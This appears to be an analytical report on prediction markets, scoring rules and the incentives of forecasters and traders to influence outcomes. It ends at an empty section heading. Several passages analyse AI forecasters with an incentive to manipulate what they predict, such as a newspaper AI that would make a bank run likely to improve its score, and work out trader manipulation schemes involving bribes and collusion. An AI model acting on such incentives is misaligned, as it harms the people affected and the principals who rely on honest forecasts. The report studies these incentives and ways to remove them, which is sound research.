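# Forecast Accuracy, Trading Profit and the Incentive to Influence Markets

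## Forecasting, trading and the ways to influence a market

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise, and traders read its price as the probability of the event. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a price of $0.60 suggests a market estimate of 60%. Registered exchanges in the United States listed about five new contracts of this kind a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

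People, firms and AI systems work in these markets, and in the older ones for shares and commodities. Some publish forecasts and others trade. The method used to score their work matters because a forecast or a trade can change the thing it concerns. A widely read warning about a bank can start a run on it, a large order moves the price, and a gambler can bribe a goalkeeper. Whether a score rewards such interference depends on what it counts, which actions are available, and how far into the future it extends.

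### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number *p* between 0 and 1. The outcome *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error, (*p* − *x*)², and lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives the example of a forecaster who reports 0.80 when the market price is $0.60. If the event happens, the forecaster's score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16.

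The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22, and a forecast of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss has no upper limit and, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out, becomes infinite when an outcome with a forecast probability of zero occurs. A Brier score on a yes/no event never exceeds 1. "Prediction loss" covers both scores and any other penalty for forecast error.

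Both are proper scoring rules, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the event has true probability *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second is the uncertainty in the event itself, which does not depend on *p*. A forecaster who reports 0.7 for an event with probability 0.5 therefore expects a score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for an honest report of 0.5. The proof assumes that *q* stays fixed while the forecaster chooses *p*, so it gives no guarantee about a forecaster whose report or other conduct changes *q*.

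### Contracts, positions and prices

A trader's position, *N*, is the number of contracts held, counted as positive if the trader gains when the price rises and negative if the trader gains when it falls. On a prediction market, the usual way to take a negative position is to buy "No" contracts, which pay $1 if the event does not happen. A trader who buys at price *m* and waits for the outcome, *x*, makes a profit of *N*(*x* − *m*) before fees. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses this identity as a starting point. For example, a trader who buys 100 contracts at $0.40 gains $60 if the event happens and loses $40 if it does not. The trader can also sell early, in which case profit depends on the sale price rather than on whether the event happens.

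Buying tends to push a price up, and the change that a trader's own orders cause is called price impact. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the pricing rule on Manifold, the platform they studied. An automated dealer holds stocks of Yes and No shares. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total, and each trade must leave the product of the two stocks unchanged. If the dealer starts with 1,000 of each, Yes costs 0.50. A trader who then spends 100 units receives about 191 Yes shares, at an average cost of 0.524, and leaves the price near 0.55. Impact is temporary if the price later drifts back and permanent if it stays. When Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 5 percentage points in randomly chosen markets, other traders reversed part of the change, but some of it was still visible 60 days later.

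Much of finance theory treats the trader as a price-taker, someone whose orders don't affect the price. This is a fair approximation for small traders in busy markets.

Settlement is the rule and the moment that determine what a contract pays. It is separate from the event because somebody has to consult a source and declare the result. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges, has proposed counting vague settlement terms against some types of contract. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) calls for criteria that are clear, objective and publicly verifiable.

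### Three objectives

The simplest objective is immediate prediction loss, which scores each forecast on its own. This objective is myopic, meaning that it credits an action only with its immediate score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on nearly this objective. For each of 1,028 past Polymarket events, at several dates before the outcome, the model searched the news available by that date and reported probabilities. The reward for each report was minus its Brier score, with a small penalty for badly formatted output. One version of the model carried a notebook from date to date, but a note earned no credit for improving a later forecast, because the method rewards each date separately.

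Profit per trade scores each purchase by the money it makes, which is *N*(*x* − *m*) at settlement or, if the position is sold earlier, *N* times the difference between the sale and purchase prices. This measure still scores each trade separately.

Long-run portfolio return is the growth of a whole account over many trades. Gains and losses compound, so an account that loses 50% and then gains 50% ends at 75% of where it began. A trade that loses money can still raise the long-run return if it makes larger gains possible later. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, with a decision every 15 to 45 minutes. They ranked the models by account value, which was cash plus open positions valued at the price buyers were currently offering. All six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The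 study did not train the models on these results, but account value could serve as a training reward. Before settlement, account value depends on prices as well as on events.

Accuracy and profit measure different skills, and the designers of these benchmarks disagree about which is the better test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, whose benchmark competes with *Prediction Arena*, object that profit mixes forecasting with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Zhang and colleagues reply in effect that profit is the harder test, since a trader must be right where the crowd is wrong. Both arguments have merit. A forecaster who copies the market price may earn a very good Brier score but will never make money. To support their objection, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite the same six models' results on Polymarket, where the average loss was 1.1%, against 22.6% on Kalshi. But the Polymarket trading began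 four weeks later and let the models choose among far more markets, which weakens the comparison. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer other support for the general point in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, noting that M6, a forecasting competition, also showed the gap between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

### Three channels of influence

Publishing a forecast can change behaviour. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this was fatal to economic forecasting. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he held that any forecast with enough authority would invalidate itself by causing activity that altered the outcome. Machine learning researchers now use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that a prediction can make its outcome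 either more or less likely. A forecast of bankruptcy may come true because it frightens off a company's lenders, while a forecast of heavy traffic may prove false because it sends drivers onto other roads.

Later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, equals the outcome it produces. Suppose publishing a forecast of *p* makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.4*p*. A forecast of 0.5 then yields a probability of 0.5, so a forecaster can publish it and still be right.

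Traders can also influence a market by placing orders, which change the price directly and need no audience for a forecast. In *Stock-Price Manipulation*, Allen and Gale (1992) present a model in which a speculator with no information can profit merely by buying and selling shares, provided that other investors think the speculator might know something. *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation* (2013) summarises their classification, which separates this trade-based manipulation from false rumours and from actions that change the asset's value. A rumour is more like a published forecast, since it also works by changing what people believe.

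The remaining way to influence a market is to act outside it. Someone can change the event, as when a player gets injured on purpose, or change its measurement, as when someone warms the thermometer that a weather contract relies on. Nechepurenko calls these outcome manipulation and resolution manipulation, and separates them because they need different remedies. A tamper-proof thermometer, for example, does not stop a player from getting injured on purpose. Regulators worry most about events that few people control. The CFTC's staff advisory of March 2026, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026), singles out contracts on injuries to individual players and on the actions of a single person or a small group, such as match officials.

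Influence through one channel can lead to influence through another. People read a contract's price as a forecast, so an order that moves the price also, in effect, changes the public forecast, which may change what people do. Trading on better information is not by itself one of these channels. A trader who only knows more than the market does not interfere with the event or the settlement, and moves the price only as a by-product of buying.

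### Incentive, ability and disposition

The question "Would this system manipulate the market?" combines three separate questions: whether the system's score would rise if it influenced the outcome, whether it has any means of influencing the outcome, and whether it would try if it had both the means and the reward.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) define precisely when a system has an incentive to influence a variable in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the system's decision and score are among the nodes. The system has an incentive to influence a variable if controlling it, in addition to making its ordinary decision, would raise the highest expected score it could achieve. One example is a question-answering system that people ask for the price of a stock a week ahead. Its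 score depends on whether its answer matches the price, so it has an incentive to influence the price. The definition ignores whether the system is able to influence the variable, so a system could even have an incentive to weaken gravity.

A system's ability to influence a market or event depends on its action space, the set of things it can do. The model in *AlphaBet* could search an archive, read articles, run code and report a number. None of its actions in training could have affected the events it was trained on, because they were already over. The traders in *Prediction Arena* could place real orders, search the web and keep notes, but they could not post messages or pay anyone. They could put no more than 15% of an account into one market, and Zhang and colleagues judged the positions too small to move prices materially.

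Everitt and colleagues analyse a proposal called the counterfactual oracle, a system that can influence the world through its answers but has no incentive to do so. A random draw decides whether people read each answer. If they do, the system receives a reward of zero regardless of accuracy. It is rewarded for being correct only when nobody reads the answer, so that the answer affects nobody.

It is harder to establish from a diagram whether an agent is disposed to act on an incentive. Everitt and colleagues assume a perfectly rational agent, which takes every available gain, but they say this assumption is almost always unrealistic. For example, life insurance gives many people a financial incentive that hardly anyone acts on. A market optimiser is any system selected or instructed to do well on a market-based score. The claim that a capable one would seek to control what it predicts requires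 an answer to all three questions.

The goal that a trained system pursues need not be its training objective, because training only makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Two forecasting systems trained only on events that are already over could have different goals. One might aim only to report its best estimate, while the other would do anything that lowered its Brier score. Both would give the same forecasts on past events and receive the same rewards, so the rewards could not favour either system. Their behaviour would differ only in use, if a chance arose to affect an event.

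The training signal can depart from the stated score. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can shift the probability that training encourages. Suppose an event has probability 0.5, and scores vary twice as much across the attempts when it happens as when it does not. With a large group, GRPO then updates the model as if the event's probability were one third. They left the division out, and in their tests restoring it made the probabilities worse while barely changing how often the model's top answer was right.

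### A running example

If an event has probability 0.5 when nobody interferes, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at $0.50, the market price is accurate.

A forecaster publishes a probability for the event and receives a Brier score. An honest report of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whether or not the event happens (0.69 under the log score).

A trader may hold up to 1,000 contracts on either side. A thousand Yes contracts cost $500 and pay either $1,000 or nothing, so the trader gains or loses $500. A thousand No contracts have the same cost and possible payouts, with the outcomes reversed. A trader who has not yet bought anything has no money at stake. Without fees or interference, the expected profit is zero in all three cases.

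We start by assuming that the trader can buy all 1,000 contracts at $0.50 without moving the price, that the contracts settle according to what actually happens, and that there is only one event and one round of trading.

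## Theory: what a forecaster scored on accuracy gains by changing the outcome

In an early paper on proper scoring rules, John McCarthy (1956) stated the assumption behind the honesty proof: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. Most later work makes the same assumption.

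A forecaster who can influence the event has another way to improve the score. The expected Brier loss is the sum of the error, (*p* − *q*)², and the uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the event's probability. Honesty removes only the error, but influence over the event can also reduce the uncertainty. A better score can therefore come from knowing more or from making the event easier to predict.

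### Why accuracy rewards predictability

In the running example the event has probability 0.5, so an honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster can raise the probability to 0.9 before reporting, and then honestly reports 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lowering the probability to 0.1 and reporting 0.1 also gives 0.09. Both changes reduce the expected loss by 0.16, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one over the other. Under the log score, both reduce the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.33.

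Every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which any dishonest report has a worse expected score, rewards extreme probabilities in at least one direction. To see why, count scores so that higher is better, which for the Brier score means putting a minus sign in front. A forecaster who reports *p* receives *S*(*p*, 1) if the event happens and *S*(*p*, 0) if it does not, so the expected score is

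*q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0).

For any one report, the expected score is a straight line in *q*. An honest forecaster gives the report whose line is highest at the true *q*, so their expected score, *G*(*q*), follows the upper edge of all these lines. That edge can only bend upwards, which means *G* is convex and is highest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. For the Brier score, *G*(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.5.

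Pushing an event's probability away from 0.5 reduces the expected loss more when the probability is already far from 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 reduces the expected loss by only 0.0001, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.91 reduces the loss by about 0.008. A forecaster who starts at 0.7 gains from any push upwards, but gains from a push downwards only if it takes the probability below 0.3. So although the forecaster cares only about predictability, it is usually easier to make the event more predictable by pushing it in the direction it already leans.

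Some proper rules do favour one outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post that grew into the main paper on this subject, gives the example of a rule with *G*(*q*) = *q*². This rule equals the Brier score plus a one-point bonus if the event happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so a forecaster without influence still scores best on average by reporting honestly, but it gives a forecaster with influence a reason to make the event happen.

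A forecaster who has already published a forecast other than 0.5 has a stake in one outcome, much as a trader with a position does. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who has published 0.9 will lose 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. In general, the difference between the two losses is 2*p* − 1, which is zero at 0.5 and grows in size towards the extremes. A forecaster who can plan both the forecast and the influence on the outcome would publish an extreme forecast and then make it come true.

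### When the forecast itself moves the event

Many forecasters can influence the outcome only by publishing their forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse this case in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write the true probability as a function of the report, *f*(*p*), which the forecaster knows and the principal does not. A report is honest if it is a fixed point, *p* = *f*(*p*). There is exactly one fixed point if the true probability always changes by no more than a fixed fraction (less than 1) of the change in the report.

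An accuracy score can reward a forecaster for departing from the only honest answer. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* makes the true probability 0.36 + 0.4*p*. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.6, where the expected Brier loss is 0.24. A forecaster who reports 0.8 instead raises the true probability to 0.68. The report is off by 0.12, which adds 0.0144 to the expected loss, but the part of the loss due to uncertainty about the outcome falls from 0.24 to 0.2176. The total is 0.232, the lowest possible for any report.

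Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the general condition for the best Brier report, unless that report is 0 or 1:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½).

The left side is the gap between the report and the event's true probability. The right side is the forecaster's influence, *f*′, multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the report that scores best is too extreme. It is too moderate if a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as when a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home.

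An honest report satisfies this condition only if it is 0.5 or the influence at that point is zero. The earlier example, *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, meets the condition because its fixed point is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero, whichever smooth, strictly proper rule the principal uses.

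The earlier post explains the result by comparing scoring to betting. Scoring a report of *p* is equivalent to letting the forecaster buy small contracts on the event at every price up to *p*. A forecaster who has bought up to the honest price owns many contracts that pay if the event happens. If buying a few more makes the event more likely, doing so is worth a slight loss because it raises the value of all the contracts already bought.

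The main example in the paper is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

This function has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the score does not favor the future in which the bank probably survives. The best report is 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054. The lowest expected loss for a report near zero is about 0.078. Under the log score, a report of 1 risks an infinite loss, and the best report is about 0.97. Both scores reward the forecaster for making a run likely and overstating its probability.

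If the slope of *f* never exceeds *L* in size, the best report can differ from the truth by at most *L*/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22*L* under the log score. When *L* is 0.25, these limits are 12.5 percentage points and between 5 and 6 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best reports for straight-line functions with slopes between 0 and 1, and the worst cases reached these limits at all slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the largest gap shrank, because the outcome then follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme report comes nearly true.

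If there are only two outcomes, a principal who can choose the scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired, but the rule must be very lopsided. If *L* is 0.4 and the principal will accept a gap of 0.01, the exponential rule in the paper penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 nearly 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee is lopsided in some form. Their exponential rule also favors one outcome. When there are several fixed points, it rewards the one that makes that outcome most likely. The reports are therefore nearly honest, but the forecaster still has an incentive to influence the outcome.

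With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, because a report can be wrong in more than one direction. For small amounts of influence, the smallest gap that a principal can guarantee is roughly proportional to the influence. To estimate typical gaps, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear functions for forecasts over five outcomes. They found the best Brier report for 948 of them and gave up on each of the rest after two minutes of computing. The distance between the report and the truth (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. It correlated only weakly with the strength of the influence (0.31). These figures apply to a forecaster who knows *f* exactly and has a great deal of influence, and they don't show how often real forecasters are in that position.

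### Does ordinary training reward influence?

The idea is older than these theorems, and its history includes a retraction. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical model trained to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory whose staff consult its forecasts. Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him. If the model forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Both forecasts are fixed points, and the post argued that the model would make the one whose outcome was easier to predict.

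An update at the top of the post says the argument is wrong. Suppose the model gives one self-fulfilling forecast 70% of the time and the other 30%. The resulting data contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so training the model to match its data leaves those proportions unchanged. The model may get better at predicting the details of each outcome, but it does not produce the easier outcome more often.

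Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatised the same disagreement among the staff of a company with a powerful prediction machine. An intern worries that the machine must choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what has already happened, and that this process might cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling forecast. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, which raises a different fear, that participants who profit by correcting a forecast might also profit from surprising events. Demski later said he meant none of the characters to be entirely right.

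John_Maxwell (2019) replied to the parable in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubting that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. The machine would have to simulate itself to account for its own next forecast, and that simulation would need another simulation inside it. This is a difficulty for a machine that predicts everything in detail, but the forecaster in the bank-run example only needs an estimate of how depositors respond to each number. It could learn this from past forecasts without simulating itself.

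The stronger objection is that the result depends on how the forecaster is trained. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* distinguishes a forecaster that optimises through its own effect on the world from one that takes the data as given. Suppose again that publishing a forecast *p* makes the event's probability 0.36 + 0.4*p*, and that the forecaster publishes 0.8. The event then happens 68% of the time, so a forecaster that takes the data as given moves its next report to 0.68. That lowers the probability to 0.632, the forecaster lowers its report again, and the reports settle at the honest 0.6. A forecaster that tries many reports and keeps the one with the best average score settles at 0.8.

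Ordinary supervised training belongs with the first of these procedures. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the outcome that occurred, and ignores the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. Machine learning engineers call this omission a stop-gradient. Reinforcement learning from the score tries different forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, including any that did so by changing the outcome. *AlphaBet*, the forecasting system described earlier, learned from Brier scores in this way, but every event in its training was already over, so its forecasts could not affect the outcomes.

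Forecasts made by taking the data as given are honest but can still cause harm. In the bank-run example, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it is above. Whether the bank probably fails therefore depends on an arbitrary starting point, although nothing in the procedure favours failure. Retraining can also fail to settle on a forecast if the public responds to forecasts by doing the opposite and overreacts.

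Treutlein and Hudson find the same tendency towards fixed points in no-regret learning and in a simple prediction market. In no-regret learning, a forecaster compares its total score with what the best reports would have earned on the same events. This comparison holds the events' probabilities fixed, so the forecaster's average shortfall approaches zero only if its average error does. In the prediction market, the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader is paid according to a proper scoring rule. If *f* has a slope of 0.4 and the rule is the Brier score, a trader with 1% of the weight maximises its expected score with a report at most 0.002 away from the event's probability. For a trader with half the weight, the gap is at most 0.1. Small traders therefore bring the market close to a fixed point, but a large one may not. The model has a single round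 and assumes that everyone knows *f*.

So the objection is right about a common kind of training, but there are several ways for the incentive to return. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four:

- A model may search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets may keep the systems with the best records, a form of selection that rewards influence even if each system's own training does not.
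- A model trained only on historical data may generalise to seeking a good score by any means once it can affect events.
- Future developers may train powerful models by methods other than gradient descent.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. Climate scientists, for example, forecast temperatures separately for several paths of future emissions. If a forecast affects the outcome only by affecting someone's choice of action, the probability of the outcome given each action doesn't depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that this can make a correct forecast possible where no single forecast would be correct. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half, and that distancing always prevents the outbreak while inaction always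 leads to one. Any single probability is then wrong, but a forecast that the outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it is correct whatever the officials decide.

Each forecast has to specify the action in detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant. The forecaster cannot change the quality of any dish but can affect which dish the professor orders, so each forecast has to specify the meal as well as the restaurant.

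Conditional forecasts create a new problem, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, as retold by Hudson, a principal must choose between two actions and wants the one more likely to succeed. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The principal asks one forecaster for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster according to the log score of the forecast for that action.

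If the forecaster is honest, the principal chooses A, and the expected log score is log 0.5 = −0.69. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and stays honest about B, the principal chooses B, and the expected score rises to 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.56. The false report about A is never tested because the principal doesn't choose A. The Brier loss gives the same incentive, since its expected value falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The principal gets an accurate forecast for B, the worse action, but the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

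Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal does not have to put a value on each one. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that the forecaster can still be given an incentive to be honest if the principal takes every action with some probability and weights the scores to compensate, but the principal must then be willing to take terrible actions occasionally. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed paying the forecaster in proportion to the principal's benefit, which requires the principal to measure that benefit.

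Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each one the difference between their own score and the average of the others'. The payments always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the principal towards a more predictable action, everyone's score improves by the same amount and the gain cancels out. Each forecaster is therefore rewarded only for being more accurate than the others.

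In the example with actions A and B, suppose two forecasters both report 0.2 for A, so that the principal takes B. Each receives an expected payment of zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 0.5, a principal who believes the more favourable forecast for each action takes A instead. The honest forecaster then expects a log score of −0.69 and the other −0.92, so their expected payments are 0.22 and −0.22. The joint lie is therefore unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under these rules, meaning every set of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone, the principal takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

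The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption, since principals usually consult several experts because they know different things. A forecaster who knows more than the others about action B, but no more about A, can expect to beat them only if the principal takes B, and so has a reason again to make A look worse. In Hudson's toy training experiments, covered later, the forecasters disagreed slightly and there was still an improvement. The general case, where forecasters have different information, remains open.

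### Scoring the error alone

Zero-sum payment works because it cancels the reward for reducing uncertainty. Another way to remove that reward might be to measure the forecaster's error directly and leave uncertainty out of the score.

Boeken and colleagues first show why some such change is necessary. They prove that even with conditional forecasts, an ordinary scoring rule cannot guarantee honesty if the forecasts may arbitrarily affect which action is chosen. For instance, the decision-maker might choose the unpredictable action whenever the forecasts are correct, so a forecaster would score better by giving incorrect ones.

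They then propose scoring the forecaster on an estimate of the error. Suppose the principal can observe *n* independent outcomes produced under the same forecast, and the event happens in a share *s* of them. For a single action, the estimate is

(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtraction removes, on average, the part of the squared difference that comes from chance. An honest forecaster then expects a score of zero whether the event has probability 0.5 or 0.9, so they gain nothing by changing that probability. The formula needs at least two outcomes for each action, because one outcome is not enough to tell whether a forecast was wrong or unlucky. It therefore cannot be used for a one-off election or most prediction-market contracts, but it could work for forecasts about many similar patients or deliveries.

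For a decision maker with a known goal, Boeken and colleagues offer an alternative that extends Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme. The decision maker pays the forecaster according to the benefit from the decision, plus a small accuracy score. If the benefits of any two actions differ by more than some known amount, and the accuracy score can never vary by more than that amount, the forecaster cannot profit by steering the decision maker to a worse but more predictable action. The forecaster can still profit from influence, but only in the direction the decision maker wants.

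*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, which penalise forecasters who misreport. The further the report is from the probability that would hold without manipulation, the more likely the audit is to catch it. Adding an audit to a proper scoring rule reduces dishonesty but doesn't eliminate it. With a natural probability of 0.6 that moves 40% of the way towards whatever the forecaster publishes, the best report under the Brier score is 0.8, as in the earlier example. An audit with an expected penalty of (*p* − 0.6)² lowers it to about 0.63. Larger penalties bring it closer to 0.6 but never all the way, because a tiny exaggeration adds almost no expected penalty and still makes the event more predictable.

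Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score and paying the forecaster a fixed amount minus the audit penalty. The forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable and does best by reporting honestly. For a human expert, this resembles a salary with a risk of punishment for false reporting. But the auditor needs some independent knowledge of the true probability to tell a misreport from an honest forecast that turned out badly. Chan also leaves open how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

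## Theory: what a trader paid in profit gains by moving the price or the event

A trader who buys *N* contracts at price *m* expects a profit of *N*(*q* − *m*), where *q* is the event's probability. A price-taker who cannot affect the event must take both *q* and *m* as given. In the running example both are 0.5, so the trader expects to make nothing. If the trader learns that the true probability is 0.6, buying 1,000 contracts at $0.50 brings an expected profit of $100. The trader would gain if the event became even more likely, but cannot make that happen. This trader can therefore expect to profit only by estimating *q* well and betting accordingly.

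That changes once the trader can influence the event or the price. Which actions are profitable then depends on whether the trader has already bought.

### Holding a position

Suppose the trader already holds the contracts and can change the event's probability from *q* to *q*′. The expected profit changes by

*N*(*q*′ − *q*).

For a trader with 1,000 Yes contracts, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 1,000 × 0.4 = $400, and lowering it to 0.1 costs $400. For a trader with 1,000 No contracts, *N* is −1,000 and the signs reverse. A forecaster scored on accuracy would gain equally from either change, but a trader with a position gains from only one of them.

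The purchase price does not appear in the formula, so a trader who paid $0.90 per contract has as much reason to influence the event as one who paid $0.10. Each percentage point is worth the same $10, whether the event is a toss-up or nearly certain. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a forecaster gains almost nothing from moving the event's probability the first point away from 0.5.

Interference usually costs something. A $300 bribe that would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 is profitable for a trader with 1,000 contracts, who gains $400, but not for one with 500, who gains $200. The bribe costs the same however many contracts the trader holds, which is an argument for limiting positions.

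Each further increase in the event's probability is often harder to achieve than the last. Suppose that raising the probability by *d* costs $2,500 × *d*². A trader with 1,000 contracts earns the most by raising it by 0.2, which brings in $200 and costs $100. A trader with 500 contracts earns the most by raising it by 0.1, which brings in $50 and costs $25. Halving the position halves the interference and cuts the net gain to a quarter, from $100 to $25.

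*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses a company that runs a market on whether a project will finish on time. The traders are employees, who can help the project along or hold it back. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that a trader works for the project's success if and only if their net position gains from it. Optimists and pessimists work against each other, so some of their effort is wasted.

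The two sides' efforts do not cancel exactly. In an example with two equally cautious traders, their combined effort raises the probability of success when the market price is below 0.5 and lowers it when the price is above 0.5. This makes the outcome less predictable, whereas an accuracy score rewards making it more predictable. The result depends on how the model represents effort. A given effort shifts the log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), by a fixed amount, which changes the probability most when it is near 0.5. When the price is low, the optimist's estimate is nearer 0.5 than the pessimist's, so the optimist expects a larger gain from effort.

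### When other traders expect the push

The $400 gain assumes that somebody sold the contracts at $0.50 without suspecting the interference. If everyone knew that the buyer would raise the probability to 0.9, nobody would sell for less than $0.90. The buyer would then expect no trading profit and would still have to pay for the interference. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, prices already reflect all the interference that traders expect.

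If other traders anticipate such a scheme, setting it up is no longer profitable, but the incentive to carry it out remains. A trader who has paid $0.90 each for 1,000 contracts expects to lose $400 if the probability stays at 0.5, so raising it to 0.9 is worth $400.

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, analyze a market in which the second trader infers the first trader's plan from the price. Alice and Bob each trade a contract once and then vote 0 or 1. The contract pays *v*, the average of their votes. They trade with an automated dealer that uses a market scoring rule, which pays a trader the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* earns (*p* − *v*)² − (*r* − *v*)².

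The price starts at 0.5. If Alice raises it, she does best to vote 1 whatever Bob does, so Bob can infer her vote from the price. He then has two options:

- He can also vote 1, which makes the contract pay 1. He moves the price to 1 and earns the square of the distance from Alice's price to 1.
- He can vote 0, which makes the contract pay 0.5. He moves the price back to 0.5 and earns the square of the distance from Alice's price to 0.5.

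If Alice raises the price to 0.9, Bob earns 0.01 by voting with her and 0.16 by voting against her, so he votes against her and she loses 0.16. At a price of 0.75, both options earn him 0.0625. Alice therefore stops there, Bob votes with her, and she earns 0.1875. If she had been sure of Bob's vote, she could have moved the price to 1 and earned 0.25. Because Bob can read her intentions, she loses a quarter of that profit to him. Under the logarithmic rule, Alice stops at 0.8 and keeps about 68% of the joint profit.

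The dealer pays for all of these profits because it has promised to trade with anyone. Without such a dealer, the money would have to come from traders who did not expect the manipulation.

This collusion depends on Bob trading. Chakraborty and Das assume that if he doesn't trade, he votes according to his private information. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours a vote of 1. Under the Brier rule, she colludes unless the probability that he doesn't trade exceeds about 95%. Above that level, she sets the price to her honest estimate of the payout. She still votes for the side she has bet on, whatever her own information suggests, so the price can reflect her honest forecast of an outcome that she has manipulated.

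### Before taking a position

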